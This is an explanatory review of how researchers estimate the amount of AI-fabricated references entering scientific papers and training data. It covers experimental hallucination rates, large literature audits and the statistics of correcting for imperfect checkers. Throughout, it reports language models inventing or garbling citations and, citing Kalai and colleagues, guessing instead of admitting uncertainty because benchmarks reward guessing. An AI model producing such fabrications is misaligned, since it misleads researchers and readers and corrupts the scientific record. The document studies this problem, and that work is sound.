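# Estimating how much AI-fabricated content enters the scientific record and AI training data

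## What counts as AI-fabricated content, and why its amount is hidden

AI-fabricated content is material that a generative AI system has made up and that a reader can easily mistake for fact, such as a citation of a nonexistent paper, a statistic nobody measured, or a scan of a nonexistent patient. Much of it comes from large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text piece by piece from learned probabilities. Scientists use LLMs to search the literature and to draft and edit manuscripts, and some of the fabrications are published. Published papers then become part of training corpora, the collections of text from which later models learn. Researchers can't count the fabrications directly, so they estimate their prevalence, the true share of papers, references or other items affected. Estimates for the same literature can differ twentyfold, partly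 because researchers use different methods and partly because they count different things.

### How a model comes to invent a reference

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the stage that fits it to the statistical patterns of an enormous body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that this stage leads to errors even if the text itself contains none. Their proof compares generating statements with an easier job, judging them. Mix true statements with random false ones, half and half, and sort them by the probability that the model gives to each: those above a certain threshold count as true, the rest as false. The rate at which the model generates falsehoods is then at least about twice the rate at which this sorting goes wrong. (Two correction terms come off the bound. Both are small when the model's probabilities are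 well calibrated and a question has far more wrong answers than right ones.)

How often the sorting goes wrong depends on the kind of fact. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows rules, but they can't work out a birthday from a rule and have to retain it from repeated appearances in the training text. For arbitrary facts like these, the expected error rate after pretraining is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had reached this result in a simpler setting, and its motivating examples included references to non-existent articles.

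A research topic doesn't determine who wrote a minor paper on it or which volume it appeared in. But language models learn well which surnames belong to a field, how its titles sound, and which journals publish it, so they can produce a plausible reference whether or not the paper exists. The errors roughly fit this account. When Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models for computer science references, the models returned the same famous papers run after run, while the share of references that did not exist rose with the claimed year of publication, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for "recent and influential" works and for "seminal and foundational" works, and every model invented more references when asked for recent work.

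Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of saying they don't know because developers optimise for tests that reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites a mathematical argument that no LLM can be right on every possible input, and later training on human ratings, which favour agreeable answers. Even so, a model need not invent an answer in any given case. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked each model to supply a reference missing from a biomedical passage. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52% of the time. Fabrications made up 10% of all its responses, the lowest rate of the 26 models, and 21% of the responses in which it did not decline.

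### Kinds of fabricated content

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. One paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, cites an article on watermarking source code by "Alex Brown and James Wilson", but Xu and colleagues searched the major databases and found no such article. Many fabricated references are chimeric, meaning they are assembled from parts of real publications. In a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were invented but used the names of real urologists, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report on an audit of biomedical references in The Lancet.

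Some references are only partly fabricated. Topaz and colleagues found that when models named a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was correct only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically right and the coauthors were invented. The researchers did not count these references as fabricated because their titles matched real papers. A study that required every field to be right would report a much higher error rate from the same output.

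A reference can also be accurate in every detail but point to a paper that does not make the claim it is cited for, which a database lookup will not catch. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, explains that he considers AI-supplied citations that are real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete a bigger problem than non-existent ones. Fabricated content also includes false statements in the body of a paper, invented data and images, and papers generated entirely by a model, which may contain all of these problems. Journals have begun to write rules for some of them. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), JAMA's latest guidance forbids AI-generated references, and allows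 AI-made clinical images only as part of formally disclosed research methods.

Most of the evidence concerns references because they are the easiest of these to check, since a checker only has to find out whether the cited work exists. But a reference to a non-existent work isn't proof by itself that a model invented it. Xu and colleagues found that a 2022 security paper, which predates ChatGPT's release, cited a conference paper that doesn't exist. The Lancet audit names deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) as other possible sources.

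LLM-assisted writing is different from fabricated content. It includes any text that a model drafted or edited, even if nothing in it is false. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from the end of 2025 show signs of LLM assistance, while the Lancet audit found a fabricated reference in well under 1% of papers. A paper can contain both. *The Fluoroscopy Paradox*, a review of radiation exposure in spine surgery, includes a declaration that its full text was drafted with Claude. After an editor asked about the references, the authors rechecked them and corrected author lists, page ranges and identifiers that the drafting had garbled.

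### Papers, references and people

The Lancet audit, which a Columbia University group carried out on 2.5 million open-access papers, shows that the rate of fabrication depends on whether one counts affected papers or fabricated references. CIDRAP reported that in the first seven weeks of 2026, one paper in 277 (36.1 per 10,000) contained at least one fabricated reference, and that there were 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The two figures agree if an affected paper has about 1.6 fabricated references on average (56.9 divided by 36.1). That is plausible, because over the whole audit, from January 2023 to February 2026, the group found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or 1.4 each, and 91% of those papers had only one or two.

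Counting per reference gives a much smaller number. Over the whole period, one in 24,000 of the 97.1 million references the group could verify was fabricated, while about one paper in 890 was affected. The growth rate also depends on the unit. Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of affected papers rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828, while fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose about fourteenfold, from roughly four, because affected papers came to contain more of them on average.

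Surveys use another unit, the person. If a researcher used a chatbot for one paper out of ten, a survey counts that researcher as a user, while a count of manuscripts includes only the one paper.

### How often models invent references on request

Experiments measure a different quantity, the share of false references a model gives when asked for references. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in June 2025 for six literature reviews on mental health, each with at least 20 citations. They requested a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments for each of three disorders. The team searched several databases, and then the relevant journal issue, before declaring a work non-existent. Of 176 references, 35 (20%) were fabricated. The share was 6% for major depression,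 which is heavily studied, and 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which are less studied. This fits the idea that models invent more where the literature is thin, although six reviews are a small sample. Of the 141 real references, 64 contained an error, most often in the DOI, the permanent identifier that should lead to the article.

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three models on ten topics in neurocritical care (intensive care for brain injury and stroke) on one day in March 2026. They switched off web browsing and asked each model for ten references per topic from 2020 or later, with instructions to answer from its training data and not to fabricate. Two specialists then checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one. They judged 85 (28%)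 to be complete fabrications: 8 of 100 from DeepSeek-V3, 27 from GPT-5.3 and 50 from Grok-4. Another 80 contained lesser errors, which brings the study's broader "hallucination rate" to 55%.

The rates of 20% and 28% don't apply to language models in general. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models, also without web search, and found that 55% of responses were fabricated, with rates for individual models ranging from 10% to 98%. The five models first released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35%. The test passages may have been harder than average, since 50 of the 69 had been published with a fabricated reference.

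A model with web search can copy a reference's record instead of reconstructing it from memory. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined ten search-equipped systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses the systems cited were dead and had no record in the Internet Archive, so they had probably never existed. These rates are well below most of those found without search, but they cover web addresses rather than papers, and a live address can still lead to the wrong source.

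### From model output to print

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, regard such laboratory rates as a probable upper bound on what happens in practice, since the experiments leave out the human who might notice. The link between the two rates is a product of three shares:

fabricated share of published references = (share that authors take from a model) × (share of those that do not exist) × (share of the non-existent ones that survive checking)

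The rate of fabricated references in published papers reveals little about how many references authors take from models or how many false ones are caught before publication. The Lancet audit verified about 39 references per paper, so its early-2026 rate comes to about one fabricated reference in 6,800. If 28% of model-supplied references are false, as in the neurocritical care test, then the share of references taken from a model multiplied by the share of false ones that go uncaught must be about 0.05%. That would be the result if authors took 1% of their references from a model and 95% of the false ones were caught, or if they took 5% and 99% were caught. The audit also misses some fabrications, and counting them would raise the 0.05% figure.

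Evidence on the first share is weak. Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) reports a survey of 10,480 researchers in which nearly half often used AI for information gathering and editing. A different Springer Nature survey, summarised in Kharkiv Polytechnic Institute Library's *Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Researchers from Springer Nature*, found that about 23% used AI to search for scientific content. Neither survey measured how many references in a finished paper came from a model. Many users may take no references from a model, since Naser found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to questions that did not ask for references.

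More is known about the last share. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of non-existent references in submissions to arXiv, a large preprint server, get past its moderators, whose job is not to audit reference lists. Of the non-existent references in bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% were still in the published version. If moderation and peer review remove so few, most of the gap between laboratory and published rates must arise earlier, because authors either never ask a model for references or remove the bad ones.

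Authors vary widely in how much they check AI output. In *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, 63% of the researchers who used AI reported that they always verify its output. Among the medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan surveyed for *The Verification Gap*, only 26.5% would check all the remaining AI-generated content after finding one fabricated reference in it. The three shares are probably not independent. An author who knows a field poorly has more reason to ask a model for references and is less likely to spot a false one, so multiplying averages will tend to understate the result. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that papers with non-existent references had authors with much shorter publication records on average.

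### Why the amount stays hidden

Many authors do not know that they have cited something false. The references look right, and a quick click on the DOI may not expose them. In the mental health experiment, GPT-4o attached DOIs to 33 fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, told Retraction Watch that many papers with one or two fabricated references are probably honest mistakes.

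Authors who knowingly use a model often don't disclose it. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, found that 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts disclosed AI use, compared with 28% to 76% in earlier surveys, which counted people rather than manuscripts. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found explicit disclosure in only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023. Not all of this is concealment. Among eating disorder researchers who had not disclosed their use, the most common reason was that it seemed too minor to mention; 16% worried about how disclosure would look. Undisclosed AI use doesn't imply that a paper contains fabricated references, but without honest disclosure, nobody can tell which papers most need checking.

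In the survey by Xu and colleagues, only 30 reviewers answered, but 77% of them did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Checking references is also slow, even with software. The same team ran 2.2 million references from computer science conferences through an automated checker, which flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants needed about a month to check those by hand, and just over half of them, 1,301, were real.

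## Turning the number of flagged items into a true rate

The software that Xu and colleagues used wrongly flagged only about one genuine reference in 1,700. But genuine references outnumber fabricated ones so heavily that about half of the flagged references were genuine. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen a population for a rare disease, and their methods also apply to fabricated references.

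### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

A checker's sensitivity is the share of fabricated references that it flags. Its specificity is the share of genuine references that it leaves unflagged, so its false-positive rate is one minus its specificity. Its precision is the share of flagged references that are fabricated. Specificity and precision are easy to confuse, but a checker can have a specificity of 99% and a precision of 8%.

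Suppose 1,000 of a million references are fabricated (0.1%), and a checker has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 900 of the fabricated references and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 genuine references, which is 9,990. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, a precision of 8.3%. Anyone who reported the flagged rate as the prevalence would give a figure of 1.09%, almost eleven times the true one.

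In general, the flagged rate is the sum of the fabrications caught and the genuine references flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Precision is the first of these two terms divided by their sum, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains. It therefore depends on both the checker and how common fabrications are. If 10% of the references in the example were fabricated, the same checker would have a precision of 91%.

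### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence, and they gave the adjustment that now carries their names. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the equation above. Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains the prevalence gives

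flagged rate = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged rate. Dividing by the denominator then scales the remainder up, mainly to account for fabrications the checker missed. In the example, the numerator is 0.01089 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.00089 and the denominator is 0.89, so the result is 0.001, the correct 0.1%.

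The researcher has to supply the specificity, and a small error in it can change the estimate greatly. In the example, where the specificity is 99%, assuming 98.9% would give an estimate of −0.012%, and assuming 99.1% would give 0.21%, about twice the true rate. A negative estimate means that no true prevalence could have produced the observed rate with the assumed error rates, so at least one of the inputs is wrong. Errors in sensitivity matter much less when fabrications are rare. Assuming 80% instead of 90% moves the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

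Researchers usually estimate both error rates from validation data, meaning items whose true status they know. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate in that case:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + Se(1 − Se)P²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − P)²/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

F is the flagged rate among the n items in the main study, and P is the estimated prevalence. Se is the sensitivity, estimated from m fabricated items, and Sp is the specificity, estimated from r genuine items. When P is close to zero, the middle term is negligible, and r largely determines how precise the estimate can be. To estimate the 0.1% in the example to within ±0.05 percentage points, a researcher would need more than 200,000 references already known to be genuine.

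Medical studies have run into this limit with much more common conditions. In a worked example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African study tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV.

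A better-known case is the April 2020 survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, which found 50 positives among 3,330 people (1.5%). *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) recounts that one estimate of the false-positive rate came from 2 false positives in 401 samples known to be negative. A 95% interval around 2 in 401 reaches up to 1.8%, so all 50 positives could have been false. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) computed intervals by several methods from 371 known negatives, and all but one of the intervals included zero. The study team responded by assembling 2,953 more negative samples. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) warn that estimates for rare diseases can be highly sensitive to this kind of uncertainty,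 and fabricated references are probably rarer than the antibodies were.

### Error rates of real checkers

The 99% in the example is generous. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five free reference checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand, 71 sound and 33 problematic. The table gives each tool's sensitivity and specificity, calculated from their counts, its precision on the test set, and the precision it would have if one reference in a thousand were problematic.

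| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision on the test set | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 52% | 48% | 0.2% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 72% | 47% | 0.2% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 61% | 51% | 0.2% |
| HalRef | 73% | 25% | 31% | 0.1% |
| RefChecker | 97% | 49% | 47% | 0.2% |

About half of most tools' flags were correct on the test set, where a third of the references had something wrong with them. If only 0.1% of references had problems, about one flag in 500 would be correct. HalRef flagged 75% of the sound references and 73% of the problematic ones, so its flags carried no information here. It would not meet Rogan and Gladen's definition of a test, which requires a procedure to do better than chance. These figures are rough because the references came from three documents, one of which supplied 26 of the 33 problematic ones, and because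 "problematic" included real works cited with the wrong authors or venue.

A larger comparison found better tools, but all of them still needed human review. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested a simple DOI lookup and 12 language models on a mixture of genuine and hallucinated machine learning references. False-positive rates ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. The DOI lookup had the lowest rate but caught only 22% of the hallucinated references. If 2% of references were hallucinated, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference, one in every 6 to 10 flags from the best checkers would be correct, compared with fewer than one in 35 from the worst. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on this measure among the tools the researchers had not developed themselves, but if only 0.1% of references were hallucinated, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct.

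Their results also suggest that a checker's specificity varies with the prompt, the date of the test and the references being checked. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September on the same references. GPT-5.1's rose from 41% to 76% on a separate set that included papers from after its training data ended, apparently because it treated unfamiliar works as suspect. Database access did not solve this, because models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it, and every database lacks some real papers. A researcher who measured specificity on older references and used it to correct counts from 2026 papers could mistake a rise in false alarms for a rise in fabrication.

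Edwards and colleagues therefore require transportable validation data, meaning that the checker makes errors at the same rates on those data as in the main study. The condition also applies to language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan-Gladen correction for such graders, with error rates estimated from human-labelled answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that the effect of a mismatch between the labelled set and the main study grows in proportion to 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the correction can add more bias than it removes when the checker is weak.

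### Checking samples of flagged and unflagged items

A two-stage audit avoids the need to know the error rates in advance. The checker sorts all the items into flagged and unflagged, and people then examine a random sample from each group. The estimate adds the two groups in proportion to their size:

prevalence = (flagged share of all items × fabricated share of the flagged sample) + (unflagged share of all items × fabricated share of the unflagged sample)

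This is equivalent to weighting each examined item by N/n, where N is the size of its group and n is the number of items sampled from that group. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), an audit of an automated literature pipeline, used these weights and hid the AI's labels from the human reviewer so that the labels could not sway the verdict. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a poor classifier can't bias the result, because a person makes the final decision on every sampled item and the classifier only determines which group the item was sampled from. A poor classifier does make the estimate less precise for the same amount of work.

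In the example of a million references, suppose people check 500 of the 10,890 flagged references. They should find about 41 fabrications, which implies roughly 900 among all the flagged references, give or take 260. The number of fabrications among the 989,110 unflagged references is harder to estimate, because there are only 100 and a sample of 1,000 will most likely contain none.

Fabricated references may remain even if a random sample contains none. If a share p of the references is fabricated, the chance that n random ones are all genuine is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The upper end of a 95% interval is therefore about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. If all 1,000 references in a sample are genuine, the upper limit is 0.3%, or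 about 2,970 undetected fabrications, when the true number is 100. Lowering the limit to 100 would take a sample of nearly 30,000 with no fabrications. About one time in ten, a sample of 1,000 would include one fabrication, which would count as 990 and double the estimate.

Auditors therefore have good reason to focus on flagged references, but an audit that checks nothing else gives just a minimum for the true rate. Naser instead sampled 75 references from each of three categories. Eight of those classed as hallucinated were real, and 4 of the probable matches could not be confirmed. Another language model with web search did this check, so the figures include its errors too.

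*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) shows why estimating missed cases from a large sample of the unflagged group requires near-perfect specificity. The study estimated how many Texas police crash reports mention a pregnant person, which no coded field records. A keyword search flagged 6,840 of 5,018,079 reports, and a language-reading model called Jev confirmed 5,333 of them. The same model then read 499,306 of the unflagged reports to estimate how many the search had missed. People checked a sample of the model's decisions without seeing its answers and found a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 1.000 to three decimals. After the Rogan-Gladen correction, the total came to 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. If the model had wrongly counted one in a thousand of the unflagged reports as mentioning a pregnant person, the sample would have contained about 500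 false cases. Scaled up to the whole unflagged group, that would have been about 5,000, almost as many as the entire count. Every checker that Badalova and Mayr or Kim and colleagues tested had a false-positive rate far higher than one in a thousand.

### Excess over baseline

Older papers offer another way round the problem. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so references in papers from before then that a database search can't match are almost all ordinary failures: a garbled title, say, or a real work that no database has indexed. Researchers can take the unmatched rate in those years as a baseline and attribute only the rise above it to fabrication:

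excess = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate expected from earlier years

If "flagged" means "unmatched", subtracting the baseline is directly related to the Rogan-Gladen correction. With no fabrications, the flagged rate equals 1 − specificity, so the baseline measures the false-positive rate. Subtracting it from the later flagged rate leaves prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In the example, the baseline is 1.000% and the later rate is 1.089%. The excess is 0.089%, slightly below the true 0.1% because the checker misses some fabrications. The main advantage of this method is that the reference lists of older papers already contain the validation sample of more than 200,000 genuine references, which would be laborious to assemble by hand.

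Zhao and colleagues applied this method to 111 million references. In Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the researchers describe a regression that compares each month with November 2022 and includes a separate constant for every cited venue. The constants keep a shift towards poorly indexed journals from looking like fabrication. To get the number of fabricated references in a month, they multiply the excess rate by the number of references. They also use the excess to work out what share of that period's unmatched references is probably fabricated:

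probable share = excess / (excess + baseline)

In the example this is about 8%, close to the checker's precision, but the method doesn't identify which 8%. It also cancels out any fabrications people were already committing before 2022, so it measures the increase since then rather than the total.

The estimate assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed on their earlier trend. If the ordinary failure rate in the example drifted up from 1.0% to 1.1% for some unrelated reason, the estimate would roughly double. One plausible reason is indexing delay. Kim and colleagues note that databases lag on recent papers, so in a 2025 audit the newest papers cite many works that are not yet indexed, while works cited in a 2020 paper have had years to appear. The venue constants don't correct for this because they absorb only differences that stay the same over time. Zhao and colleagues took some precautions.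 For instance, they found non-English publications among the unmatched biomedical references and excluded venues that had appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. They also report that the unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, which makes a sudden change in ordinary errors less likely but can't rule it out. Estimates of AI-written text based on marker words, which models use more than people did, need the same assumption about vocabulary.

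### How 17% became 0.14%

*The 17% Gap* (İlter, January 2026) reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 recent survey papers on language models and generative AI were "phantoms" that led to no existing work. That November, İlter withdrew the claim and published a new audit of the same 50 papers. It found 13 fabricated or probably fabricated references among 9,012, a rate of 0.14% (95% interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

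The first audit used a program that extracted the text from PDFs, picked out DOIs and arXiv identifiers, and tried to look them up. For references without a usable identifier, it searched two databases for the title and scored the best match by how many characters would have to change to turn one title into the other. A score of 85% or more counted as valid, and a score of 50% to 85% counted as a sloppy citation of a real work. Anything lower counted as a phantom, and 939 of 5,514 references fell into this class.

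The reported interval, 16.0% to 18.0%, was narrow, but it accounted only for sampling error and not for the program's own mistakes. İlter argued that 17.0% was too low, since some of the 32.3% of references that the program had classed as "unknown" were probably phantoms as well. He also projected that half of all verifiable citations would be lost within about four generations of survey papers. But the paper's own breakdown attributed 78.5% of the phantoms to garbled text extraction, and the headline figure still included them.

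For the second audit, İlter took the reference lists from the LaTeX source files used to produce the PDFs, which avoids most extraction errors. After automated matching against several databases, İlter judged 326 references individually. İlter could then trace the 939 phantoms. The new audit automatically verified 652 of them as the works cited. Another 208 matched nothing in the reference lists and were probably scraps of tables, captions and broken lines that the first program had mistaken for citations. İlter reviewed 37 by hand and found none fabricated. The last 42 were real works with a faulty identifier, non-academic sources such as web pages, or references that the audit could not check.

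Lost spaces caused many of the errors. When the extraction dropped the space after a DOI, the search pattern also captured the text that followed, because it allowed letters, dots and slashes. The program then looked up a DOI with the word "URL" and a web address attached, failed to find it, and recorded the identifier as invented. This happened in 116 of the 154 cases that İlter had called "broken links". Another 33 identifiers were cut short, and the remaining 5 had the form of complete arXiv DOIs. Missing spaces inside titles also disrupted the title search. The extraction recovered nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained a third of the references and 9 of the 13 fabrications.

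None of the 939 references flagged as phantoms was fabricated, so the first audit had a precision and a sensitivity of zero. The Rogan-Gladen correction couldn't have fixed this, because it can't recover a true rate from flags that catch no fabrications. A small second stage of checking would have exposed the problem. If İlter had looked up 100 random phantoms and found no fabrications, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3% of the phantoms, or about 0.5% of all the references checked. İlter now recommends verifying a sample of positive findings by hand before reporting any prevalence.

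### Chimeric references

The fabrications that the second audit did find were mostly chimeric, and they show why checkers also have trouble with sensitivity. In one typical pattern, a real contribution, such as a method called ContrastiveMix, appears with authors, a title, a venue and an identifier that each suit the topic but do not belong together. Even the DOI may begin with the right publisher's prefix. A reader who recognises the method and the conference has little reason to check further.

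Automated matching placed only two of the nine chimeric references in the category meant for them, where the title resembles a real one but the authors differ. That category held 67 references in all. The title search missed five others because their altered titles no longer led to the real work, and the remaining two passed as variants of a real title. Two chimeric references carried the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted, so identifiers could mislead as well. A stricter title threshold would catch more chimeric references, but it would also flag more genuine references with typing errors or changed titles.

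*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found the same mixtures. In seven of its hybrid cases, at least one listed author was correct. Settling a hybrid case often took more manual work than the auditors thought a peer reviewer could be expected to do.

Some odd references have innocent explanations. İlter found one that credits a 2023 feature article in Nature to "Jo, A." instead of its two authors. The name seems to come from the illustrator's credit, Paweł Jońca, which suggests that software harvested the metadata badly. İlter counted this as an error in citing a real work, along with 41 references that had faulty identifiers. The chimeric references don't prove that a language model was involved either, since someone working from memory or a corrupted reference manager could produce some of the same mixtures. But the same invented coauthors recur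 on different entries, which is hard to explain as independent mistakes.

Two of the 50 papers contain 11 of the 13 fabrications. About 2% of the references in those two papers are fabricated (11 of 530), compared with 2 of nearly 8,500 in the other 48. The interval of 0.08% to 0.25% is too narrow for survey papers in general because it is calculated as if each reference were an independent draw. Another sample of 50 surveys could easily have included no papers like those two, or several. There is further uncertainty because no second person checked İlter's verdicts and four references remained unresolved. Counting all four as fabricated would raise the rate only to 0.19%.

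## Checking references against bibliographic databases

In 2026, two teams searched for fabricated references in PubMed Central (PMC), the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical papers, and found rates that differed by a factor of about twenty. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of the references in the archive's August 2025 papers were fabricated. The Lancet audit's figures for early 2026 come to about 0.014% of the references it verified. Both teams checked millions of references, so chance can't explain the gap. It must come from which references each team checked and how each decided that a work does not exist.

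### The steps of a reference check

A check begins by extracting each paper's reference list. A program can copy the list directly from PMC's structured format or from the LaTeX source files that many arXiv authors upload. For other papers, it has to find the references in a PDF. Extraction errors can account for most of an estimate. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, cut an estimate from 17.0% to 0.14% after switching from PDFs to source files. Zhao and colleagues took 30.8 million arXiv references from source files and 13.3 million from PDFs. They also tried three extraction methods on the same 2,201 papers. For any two methods, 85% to 94% of the references found by either were found by both.

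The next step, parsing, splits each reference into authors, title, journal and year. Zhao and colleagues searched by title only, so they left out the 18.2% of references that had no title (some fields customarily omit them). Their software looked up each remaining title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two open catalogues of scholarly works, and compared it with the 20 most similar records. It accepted a record if three or fewer single-character edits would turn one title into the other, if the longer title began or ended with the shorter one, or if the differences came to at most a tenth of the two titles' combined length. This search matched 95.1% of the references.

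Many of the others cited news articles, government reports or software rather than academic works. The team used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to identify these, and removing them lowered the unmatched share to 2.33%. The team then used a language model to extract the titles from the original reference strings where the parser had garbled them. A second search with the corrected titles lowered the share to 1.54%.

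The last search used Google Scholar, which covers more than the open catalogues but also lists works found only in other papers' reference lists. A fabricated reference can gain such an entry from the paper that cites it, so Zhao and colleagues accepted these entries only if at least three papers cited the work. Some of the references still unmatched were not fabricated, so the team counted only the excess over the November 2022 baseline. Most of the smaller audits had people judge the remaining references instead.

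### Rates in four collections

Zhao and colleagues applied this procedure to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, PMC and SSRN (a preprint server used mainly by social scientists). The table gives their estimates for August 2025. It also shows how much the share of papers with a few unmatched references and the share with many rose over the study period.

| Collection | Excess rate | Fabricated references that month | Rise in papers with up to 10% unmatched | Rise in papers with 50% or more unmatched |
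|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.10 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.17 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PMC | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

SSRN has by far the highest rate but relatively few references. If 767 references are 1.91% of the month's total, that total was about 40,000, compared with about 860,000 for arXiv. SSRN has also taken in many papers from outside the social sciences through partnerships with journals, but Zhao and colleagues found a similar rise when they repeated the analysis with social science papers alone.

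The study's best-known figure is its estimate of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The data ended in August, so the team fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts and extended it to December. PMC accounts for 64% of the August total, so most of the projection depends on the collection where the Lancet audit found far fewer fabrications. The team scaled up the PMC count from a random 10% sample of the archive's recent papers.

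The new unmatched references are spread thinly over many papers. Papers with at least half of their references unmatched hardly became more common outside SSRN, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a few heavily contaminated manuscripts can't explain the rise. Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and were higher for single authors and small teams than for large teams. Before 2023, the last authors on affected papers had published 27% (PMC) to 73% (SSRN) fewer papers than those on comparable papers. By 2025 this gap had largely closed, so the authors most likely to cite fabricated works were publishing much more than before.

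Fabricated references were also more common in arXiv subfields where authors appeared to use LLMs more, with a correlation of 0.441. The team measured LLM use by running Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on a sample of 127,182 abstracts. A measure based on word frequencies gave a correlation of 0.363. Squaring the larger figure shows that LLM use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Some of the correlation could arise if fast-moving subfields both adopt LLMs early and cite work too recent for the catalogues to have indexed. But the relationship also holds across individual papers, which makes it more likely that LLMs are responsible for much of the rise.

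### The Lancet audit

The Lancet team started from identifiers instead of titles. PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, assigns each paper a PubMed identifier (PMID), which the structured reference lists in PMC often include. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the team extracted 125.6 million references from papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. It kept the 97.1 million that had a PMID and excluded the other 23%.

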